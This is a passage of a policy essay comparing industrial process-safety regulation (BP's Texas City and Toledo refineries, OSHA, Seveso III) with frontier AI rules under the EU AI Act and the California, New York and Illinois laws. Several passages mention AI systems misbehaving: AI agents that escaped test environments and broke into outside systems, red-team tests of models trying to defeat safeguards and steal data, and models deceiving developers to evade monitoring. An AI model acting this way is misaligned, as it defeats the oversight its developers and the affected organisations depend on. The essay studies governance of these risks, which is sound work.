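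BP therefore paid about $85 million in penalties, less than 6% of what the explosion cost. Unlike West Fertilizer, BP could pay for the harm, so in Shavell's model it would have taken proper care without a regulator if it had known how likely an accident was. BP's executives apparently did not know this. They left process safety to each site's managers and judged those managers by injury rates.

The settlement terms probably did more for safety than the fine. In 2010 BP agreed to set aside at least $500 million for safety at the refinery, hire independent experts to monitor the work and send OSHA quarterly reports. By July 2012, seven years after the explosion, OSHA had verified that BP had corrected all the violations behind the $50.6 million fine. Four more workers died at the refinery between 2006 and 2008, one when the top blew off a pressure vessel and the others in more ordinary accidents,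 such as an electrocution.

### The refinery and chemical programmes

OSHA's refinery programme began in June 2007 and finished its last inspections in 2011. A trial version for other chemical sites started in 2009 and became national in November 2011. The chemical inspections were shorter than the refinery ones, and more than 40% were at ammonia refrigeration plants. Marshall (2012), in a talk called *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*, compared both programmes with what came before them.

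| Inspections | Citations per inspection | Proposed penalty per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| PSM inspections before 2007 | 2.3 | $2,950 |
| Refinery programme | 11.2 | $76,800 |
| Chemical programme (trial) | 8.4 | $31,600 |

The figures for the chemical programme cover only the 173 inspections that led to citations, so they overstate what a typical visit found. The number of refinery inspections is less clear. An OSHA official quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *ASSE* counted 165 inspections by June 2009, with 681 violations. That is about four violations per inspection, but the same official gave an average of 11.5. The count of 165 may include separate inspections of contractors working at the same refineries.

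Both programmes found much the same faults.

| PSM element | Share of PSM citations, refineries | Share of PSM citations, chemical sites |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| Process safety information | 17.4% | 20.9% |
| Operating procedures | 17.1% | 14.0% |
| Process hazard analysis | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| Management of change | 9.0% | 5.5% |

It is much harder to tell whether accidents fell. OSHA recorded 36 fatal or catastrophic releases at refineries between May 1992 and the start of the programme, about 2.4 a year. At that rate, 12 would be expected over the next five years, or six if the inspections had halved the rate. Even then, there would be only about a 60% chance of a count low enough (six or fewer) to be a statistically significant drop. Refineries also changed in other ways over those years, partly because BP's losses frightened the rest of the industry.

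OSHA calls its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard effective but does not claim a measured effect. Its page on revising the standard, *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*, adds that major incidents "have continued to occur". An assessment by EPA (2015) examined whether anyone could evaluate the effect of the agency's own inspections on accidents. The case for inspection therefore rests mainly on what inspectors found and made firms fix, which is decent evidence that inspections reduce hazards but weaker evidence that they reduce deaths.

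### Can a regulator judge a firm's safety management?

A careless firm can satisfy the process safety management (PSM) standard on paper, so the standard does little good unless someone outside the firm can tell a good hazard analysis from a bad one. At Texas City, an inspector who asked for BP's analysis would have received it, but only one who understood distillation would have asked why BP thought nobody could overfill the tower.

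A dispute over another BP refinery, near Toledo, Ohio, shows how hard this can be even for experts. OSHA inspected it under the refinery programme in 2009 and proposed $2.87 million in fines for 65 wilful violations. Many concerned the pipes that lead to pressure relief valves. If friction in such a pipe lowers the pressure too much, the valve can open and close rapidly and break. An industry code limits the pressure loss to 3% of the pressure at which the valve opens, but allows more if "an engineering analysis" supports it. BP's policy allowed up to 7% on existing equipment.

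OSHA argued that the 3% limit was the only accepted practice. In *Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc.*, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent panel that hears such disputes, disagreed because the code allowed exceptions. Its ruling left two violations and a $7,000 fine. The commission did not have to decide whether BP's analysis was sound, since OSHA had based its case on the 3% limit. OSHA had taken all its pressure figures from a $6 million study that BP had commissioned.

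EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries* (2018) welcomed the ruling as a relief from a vague standard. Because PSM leaves such details to industry codes, a regulator has to win the technical argument. The ruling also weakens an earlier statistic from the Center for Public Integrity, a group of investigative journalists. The group calculated that two BP refineries accounted for 97% of the flagrant violations that inspectors found at refineries over three years, as ISHN's *Two BP refineries account for 97 percent of willful violations* reported in 2010. Many of these alleged violations were not upheld.

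In September 2022 an explosion at the Toledo refinery killed two workers. Liquid had built up in a drum meant for fuel gas, and while the workers were trying to deal with it, a vapour cloud formed and ignited. OSHA again found breaches of PSM, along with poor training, according to the Sentinel-Tribune's *Federal investigators find operating, training deficiencies* (2023). The fault was different from the one in the valve dispute, so the explosion doesn't prove that OSHA was right about the 3%.

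Critics of this kind of regulation reply that inspectors end up checking paperwork, because most PSM duties require firms to write something down, and firms respond by writing more. BP's ticked boxes support this criticism, but the citations support it only in part. Marshall lists the twelve most common types of PSM citation in the refinery programme, which total 455 citations. Of these, 164 were for defective equipment left in use, recommendations not acted on, or tests done late or never. One refinery had 23 findings from a 1996 hazard analysis still unresolved.

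Another 71 citations were for failing to document that equipment met good engineering practice. These covered physical hazards, including a relief valve set to open at 540 pounds per square inch on a vessel rated for 480. Some citations were trivial, such as one for an investigation report that did not give its starting date.

### Inspectors and the Board in 2025 and 2026

OSHA merged the two programmes in January 2017. The merged programme covers every PSM site, including refineries, and states must take part. OSHA picks sites from EPA's register, earlier citations, lists of explosives firms and local knowledge, and still uses the changing list of questions. Team leaders must have taken three PSM courses and worked on six PSM inspections.

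In 2019 OSHA told the Chemical Safety Board that 411 federal and 293 state staff had some training in process safety management (PSM), according to the Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019). That was a big improvement on 2007, when an OSHA official said the only fully trained and experienced team in the country had three or four inspectors, but it is still few for the work. If all 704 spent about 1,800 hours a year on inspections alone, and each inspection took 1,000 hours, they would need about seven years to inspect the 8,970 employers OSHA thinks are covered. Most sites are simpler than refineries, so inspecting them all would take fewer hours, but most of these staff also have other work. Full coverage would be easier for a regulator with a handful of firms, such as the EU's AI Office, provided that it can hire the specialists.

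The Board accepted OSHA's changes and closed its recommendation on inspections. By 2025, twenty years after the explosion, only one of the Board's 26 Texas City recommendations was still open, according to ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary*. The open recommendation is that OSHA revise its management of change rules, which apply to new pipes and procedures but not to mergers, staff cuts or smaller budgets. BP never formally reviewed how its cuts would affect safety, and PSM did not require it to.

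The Chemical Safety Board may be closed. The Trump administration had already moved to eliminate it when a chemical tank failed at Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026 and killed 11 people (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). In June the administration still wanted to close it (Maui News, *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*). The Board cannot fine anyone or write rules. But while OSHA and EPA investigate whether a firm broke their rules, the Board also examines whether the rules and the inspectors were good enough, as it did when it counted OSHA's nine inspections.

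## The EU AI Act's tier for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers, much as Seveso III sorts sites. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for the developers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025.

### Two tiers of model

The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other firms can build into their products. Because that definition includes no measurable threshold, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the numbers set during training, typically takes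 about that much computation.

The test has exceptions. A model that took 10^24 operations to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model that took fewer than 10^23 is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Like the Seveso Expert Group's answers, the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market, must do in each tier.

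| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
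| Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | No | Yes |

The open-source exemptions apply only if anyone can download, change and share the model for free. They don't cover models in the upper tier, because publishing a dangerous model doesn't reduce the danger.

### High-impact capabilities

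*Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text places a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The legal test is what a model can do, and compute is only evidence of that. Seveso III applies its tonnage thresholds without such a test, so an operator with 25 tonnes of chlorine can't argue that its chlorine is less dangerous than usual.

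The test also covers a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if it performs as well as the leading models, but this part has had little practical effect. The Act expects the Commission to specify benchmarks and other tools for judging capability, but it had not yet done so when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. Compute was still the only thing that obliged a provider to notify the Commission, so a company that matched the leading models with 8 × 10^24 operations could wait for the Commission to act.

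The definition is also relative. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as models improve, so a new model could exceed 10^25 operations and still fall short of the most advanced models of its day. This makes sense for abilities nobody has dealt with before, but less sense for a fixed danger such as help with making a pathogen, because a model that could give such help in 2025 can still give it when better models exist.

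The Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or Council can block. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. By contrast, changing a tonnage in Annex I of the Seveso Directive takes a new law.

### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

*Article 52* in the same consolidated text gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the computers in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total training computation before the main run starts. A company planning a run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations should notify the Commission before the model exists, give the estimate to two significant figures, and explain how it made the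 estimate. If the estimate is below 10^25, the company has to keep checking, because later training adds to the total.

With its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission won't accept good safeguards as a reason to put a model in the lower tier. Safeguards are how a provider meets its upper-tier duties, just as a well-designed valve helps a chlorine site pass inspection without making the site smaller.

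The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's argument against the classification. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepted the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

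This procedure is a clear improvement on the retail exemption, which West Fertilizer could use without telling anyone. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must give an official its reasons if it thinks the model shouldn't be in the upper tier.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a page on the law firm's site. They include

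- the number of parameters,
- the quality or size of the training data,
- the computation used in training,
- benchmark results and the model's autonomy and access to tools, and
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

A single annex therefore contains three of the four kinds of threshold that the California working group described. The Commission can weigh them together, which helps in hard cases but makes its decisions difficult to predict. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider, whose duties date back to the day the model met the test.

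Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of upper-tier models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. It doesn't require the Commission to publish notifications, providers' objections or its decisions on them. An outsider who finds a model missing from the list can't tell whether its provider persuaded the Commission to leave it off, stayed under the 10^25 threshold or failed to notify the Commission. This is another case of null compliance, but only for the public, since the Commission knows which providers have notified it.

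### What counts towards 10^25

Under the European Commission's general rule, a provider should count all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material that a model writes), including what the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
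| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No |
| Research experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during training | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns from | No |

Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^24 operations on the main training run, 2.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. If the company kept only a tenth of the synthetic data and counted only that tenth, the total would be 8.25 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission requires the company to count the discarded data too, because it had to generate all of the data to find the good part.

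Providers may choose how to estimate training compute. They can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would pass 10^25 operations after about 29 days. Providers can also work from the model's design, since the total is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data.

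The estimate needs to be accurate only within 30%, so a company that honestly reports 9.9 × 10^24 could have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. This leaves as much room for a convenient estimate as an ammonia charge does, but the Commission expects providers to record their assumptions, which officials can then question.

Two of the exclusions could let companies game the threshold. Under one, a company could publish synthetic data it generated and, on a literal reading, stop counting the computation used to generate it. The Commission made this exclusion because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public material, but that reason doesn't apply to a company that generated the data itself.

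In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. If a company spends 5 × 10^25 operations training a large model and 4 × 10^24 on a small one that learns from it, the large model's training doesn't count towards the small one's total, but the operations used to generate private training data for the small model do. The small model might still fall in the upper tier, because the guidelines treat whatever a provider develops after its main training run as the same model. They don't explain how this fits with excluding the large model's training, and the answer could decide a distilled model's tier.

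### Modifying another company's model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further. If each of them became a provider, thousands of small companies would have to meet the Act's duties. Under the guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of its modified version only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 10^25.

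A modifier often cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute. It then uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for an upper-tier model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the original was in the upper tier, the modifier inherits that tier and must notify the Commission.

The limit is relative because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. The Commission admits that few modifications currently come near it. The rule is therefore good at sparing small firms, but it does little about dangerous modifications, because computation is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the danger. Removing the safety training from a downloadable model takes far less than a third of the original compute.

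The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is a heavy responsibility for a company that publishes its model's parameters, because it can't withdraw them.

### The model report beside the Seveso safety report

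Article 55 of the Act contains the four main upper-tier duties: evaluating the model, mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. It states them briefly, and the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code that summer, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

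A company that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission may treat its commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that such a company may also receive more requests for information and access.

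Under the Code, a company writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk in general, and a model report, which applies the framework to a particular model. The model report is the nearest equivalent to the Seveso safety report.

| Matter | Seveso III, upper tier | AI Act and Code of Practice, upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hazards | Accident scenarios and their causes | Tests and analysis covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
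| Showing that measures are enough | Demonstrate that they are adequate | Explain why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside check | The authority examines the report | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can read the report |
| Timing | Before construction or operation | By the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases |
| Official conclusion before starting | Yes, for a new site | No |
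| Regular review | At least every five years | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| After an accident | Inform the authority as soon as practicable | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Emergency plans | Internal and external, with tests every three years | No external plan |
| Public access | The report on request, minus confidential parts | A summary where necessary |
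| Security | Not a main subject of the report | Protect the model's parameters from theft |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, doesn't have to approve a report before a model goes on sale. Waiting for approval would be costly for companies that release several models a year. But the most useful time to question a company's reasoning is before release, particularly if the company plans to publish the model's parameters.

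More surprisingly, the AI Act's upper tier includes no duty to plan for emergencies. For example, it doesn't require anyone to prepare hospitals for a disease made with a model's help, or network operators for an attack by a model.

Like Seveso III, the Act doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code, a company defines its own criteria and then argues that it has met them. This argument is harder for an AI company to support than for a chemical company, because an engineer can calculate how far a cloud of chlorine will spread, while a test on a model may miss an ability that users later find.

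### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is the argument and supporting evidence a company uses to show an official that something is safe. Industries such as energy and petrochemicals turned to safety cases after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics argued that design rules didn't make firms think about the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI published in October 2024, was an early attempt to work out what a safety case would look like for a general-purpose model.

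A safety case has four parts, and the researchers sketch each of them for an imaginary chatbot that took 10^26 operations to train.

- *Scope.* Anyone with a free account can use the model. The case expires once improvements exceed a margin, such as extra training worth more than 10% of the original compute.
- *Objective.* The chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million a year.
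- *Argument.* The model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, because it stays below a set of red lines for dangerous abilities.
- *Evidence.* Test results, reports from outsiders who tried to misuse the model, and experts' reasons for drawing the red lines where they did.

No record of safe use could confirm that a company meets the objective, because the number is so small that showing it statistically would take about 30 million accident-free years. The argument therefore depends on whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability and whether the red lines are in the right place. The researchers present the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim it is sufficient for any real model.

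This kind of "inability" argument also stops working once models have dangerous abilities. A company must then argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and the researchers concede that nobody yet knows how to assure this reliably. Critics of safety cases in older industries say that they give false comfort, because a good one is hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. BP's hazard analysis at Texas City had ruled out the tower overfill that led to the 2005 explosion.

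Since 2024, work on safety cases has mostly focused on particular arguments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) breaks down the claim that a model can't meaningfully help with cyberattacks into smaller, testable claims. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) addresses the harder problem of a model that might try to steal data from the company running it. One team plays the misbehaving model and tries to defeat the safeguards, and its success rate serves as evidence about the real system. In 2025, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to an actual product in a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of sabotage.

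The Code's model report requires much of the same reasoning as a safety case, though the Code doesn't use that name. The company must justify its decision to go ahead and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* calls scope.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The upper-tier duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August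 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can decide whether to use any of these powers. It may leave a deficient model on the market, whereas a Seveso authority must close a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September *New York Times* count of about 40 people in the AI safety unit. If twenty companies had upper-tier models, 36 people working 220 days a year would have nearly 400 days for each company, compared with the 80 to 150 days that a British team spent on a refinery.

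So the number of staff looks less worrying than it sounds. But an AI company may replace its best model within months, while a refinery changes slowly. The AI Office must also develop its own methods while it enforces the rules, because the outside firms that test models are new and don't yet use consistent methods. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

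The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Providers of upper-tier models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then, and read the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter because AI companies' staff know far more than outsiders about what happens before release.

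In October the Commission sent further requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked for details of the breaches and whether any victims were in the EU. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the Act's first enforcement test. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

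### Models used only inside the company

It is unclear whether the Act's duties cover unreleased models, and the planned investigations depend on the answer. According to Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the largest confirmed role in its incident.

The case against coverage rests on the Act's definitions. Its duties apply to providers who place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets these provisions as excluding such models from the Act altogether. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers raised the same doubt in October because the incidents had happened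 during testing.

Andrš argues that companies can't assume that models they use only in-house are exempt, and the European Commission's guidance supports this. Under its guidelines, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the use is essential for a product or service that the company supplies to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a company's chatbot could qualify. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but the Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that this exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk.

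The preamble is a weaker basis than it looks because EU courts use preambles to interpret a law's articles and don't let them create duties that the articles lack. The passage also concerns a model that a provider builds into its own AI system and then sells or puts into service, and the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use *in the Union*. A company could therefore run its strongest model only for its staff in California and argue that it hasn't put a system into service in the EU.

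The Commission has a better argument if the company releases the model, whether before or after the incident. Under the guidelines, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, which starts with its main training run. The model's escape from a test could then be evidence that the provider assessed the risk badly, which is how people familiar with the matter described the possible case to Bloomberg. This argument would not help the Commission if the company never released the model.

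Seveso III has no such gap because it applies to whatever is on the site, including substances that, like the dioxin at ICMESA, are not products. The AI Act is a product-safety law that regulates models mainly when they reach a market, but a model can break into another company's computers without being on sale. The gap could also let a company stay out of the upper tier by keeping a very capable model in-house, using it for research and to train smaller models, and selling only the smaller ones. Andrš considers internal use especially important if AI systems start to build their successors, since most of that work would happen before any release.

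## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and federal proposals

Three American states have passed laws that apply to a developer from the moment it starts training a very large model, which avoids the EU's difficulty with models that a company never sells. California passed the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the heaviest duties in the Illinois law start in 2028.

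Much of the laws' wording is identical. New York's original text was different. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed to replace it, and in March 2026 she signed a version that follows California's.

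The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see an emerging patchwork in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Both descriptions have some merit, because the states agree on which companies to regulate but differ on how to check those companies.

### The compute line and the revenue line

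All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained or started training one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer and has much more extensive duties.

The 10^26 figure is a definition, whereas the EU's 10^25 is a presumption that a provider can contest. A developer in California can't avoid the law's duties by showing that its model is harmless, and officials can't designate a dangerous model trained with less compute. In this respect the state laws are closer to the Seveso Directive's tonnage thresholds than to the AI Act.

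The state laws give much less detail than the European Commission on how to count training compute. They include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on training and fine-tuning and 3 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the Commission's counting rules, but the company could argue that it is 8 × 10^25 under the state laws, which is below their 10^26 threshold, and that it therefore has no duties under them.

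California and New York also differ from the EU in how they treat firms that modify another company's model. In both states, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. Suppose a firm takes another company's model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own. The EU would treat the firm as the provider of a new model because it added more than a third of the original compute. On a plain reading, it would not be a frontier developer in either state.

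### What each class owes

The shared duties are easiest to see side by side. The last column shows what sets each one off.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Capability |
| Published frontier AI framework, reviewed yearly | No | Yes | Capability |
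| Summaries for the state of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | Capability |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about following its framework | Capability |
| Whistleblower protection (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | Capability |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Yes | Yes | Incident |

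The frontier AI framework is the core of the scheme. In it, a large developer describes how it handles ten matters, including the capability thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using them in-house. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the laws limit to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

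The laws set no minimum for the content. SB 53 does not prescribe any particular standard, as an analysis for the California State Assembly notes, and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

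A developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, even if nobody is hurt. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also rewards companies for promising little. A company can change its framework if a promise becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The main deterrent to a weak framework is therefore the embarrassment of having to publish it.

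Using enough compute to count as a frontier developer brings few duties unless the company also has enough revenue to count as a *large* one. A smaller developer's transparency report consists of the company's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Most companies would put these on a product page anyway. The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that conceals a critical incident has broken the law but faces no fine under it.

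Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York and Illinois up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, about a two-hundredth of the EU's 3% maximum.

### What counts as an incident

The laws define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that results in death or injury,
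- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about,
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers near misses. If thieves copied a frontier model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft. The escapes that led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not qualify either, unless they injured someone, did more than $1 billion of damage or involved that kind of deception. By contrast, OSHA's process safety standard requires employers to investigate any incident that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. The AI field has had few disasters to learn from, and near misses offer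 lessons without the same harm, so leaving most of them out looks like the weakest part of the template.

A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require it to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) stresses that New York exempts the reports from its public records law. California and Illinois do the same. The public will see only yearly summaries with the names removed, which may reveal very little because so few companies file.

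Secrecy also makes it harder for states to learn from each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share the reports through a platform financial regulators already use.

### What revenue has to do with risk

California's legislature explained in SB 53 that it set the revenue threshold to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) lists several changes made in response to the bill's opponents. These included raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing both independent audits and the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers.

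Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A well-funded start-up could raise $2 billion, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and have almost no sales. It would have to publish the product-page report, while an established company with the same model would have to meet all the requirements. Applying the compute threshold first answers one of the California working group's objections to size thresholds, because a company that is only experimenting with AI won't reach 10^26 operations. It doesn't answer the objection about influential small firms. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

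Under Shavell's theory, the revenue threshold in the state laws looks backwards. Judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, most need duties imposed in advance, but the laws spare such start-ups the heavy duties and place them on companies that could pay for an accident.

There are still decent reasons to use a revenue threshold. Writing a framework, testing for dangerous abilities and paying staff to do both cost about the same at any size, so they burden small firms more. Revenue also rises with the number of customers, and a model with more users gives more people the chance to misuse it. Finally, revenue is hard to game, because accountants record it, the total includes any parent company's revenue, and no sensible firm would give up $20 million in sales to avoid publishing a document.

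Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics worry the thresholds create a regulatory cliff. This worry seems more justified for compute than for revenue, because a company can plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the compute threshold, and lose little.

The bigger practical defect is delay, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up with $100 million in revenue in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not be a large developer until January 2028, when its model might already have had millions of users for a year. A test based on training spending or funds raised would cover the company sooner.

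### Three answers to self-classification

In all three states, the developer decides for itself whether it has passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. The laws differ in how an outsider might notice a mistake.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
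| Registration and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| First public summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The attorney general of each state sues for the main penalties.

**California** relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish its framework and send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but it never has to declare that it is a large developer. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders again face null compliance, meaning they can't tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. They would have to estimate its training compute. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) could report only analysts' estimates that a few models, from companies including OpenAI and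 xAI, had passed the law's compute threshold.

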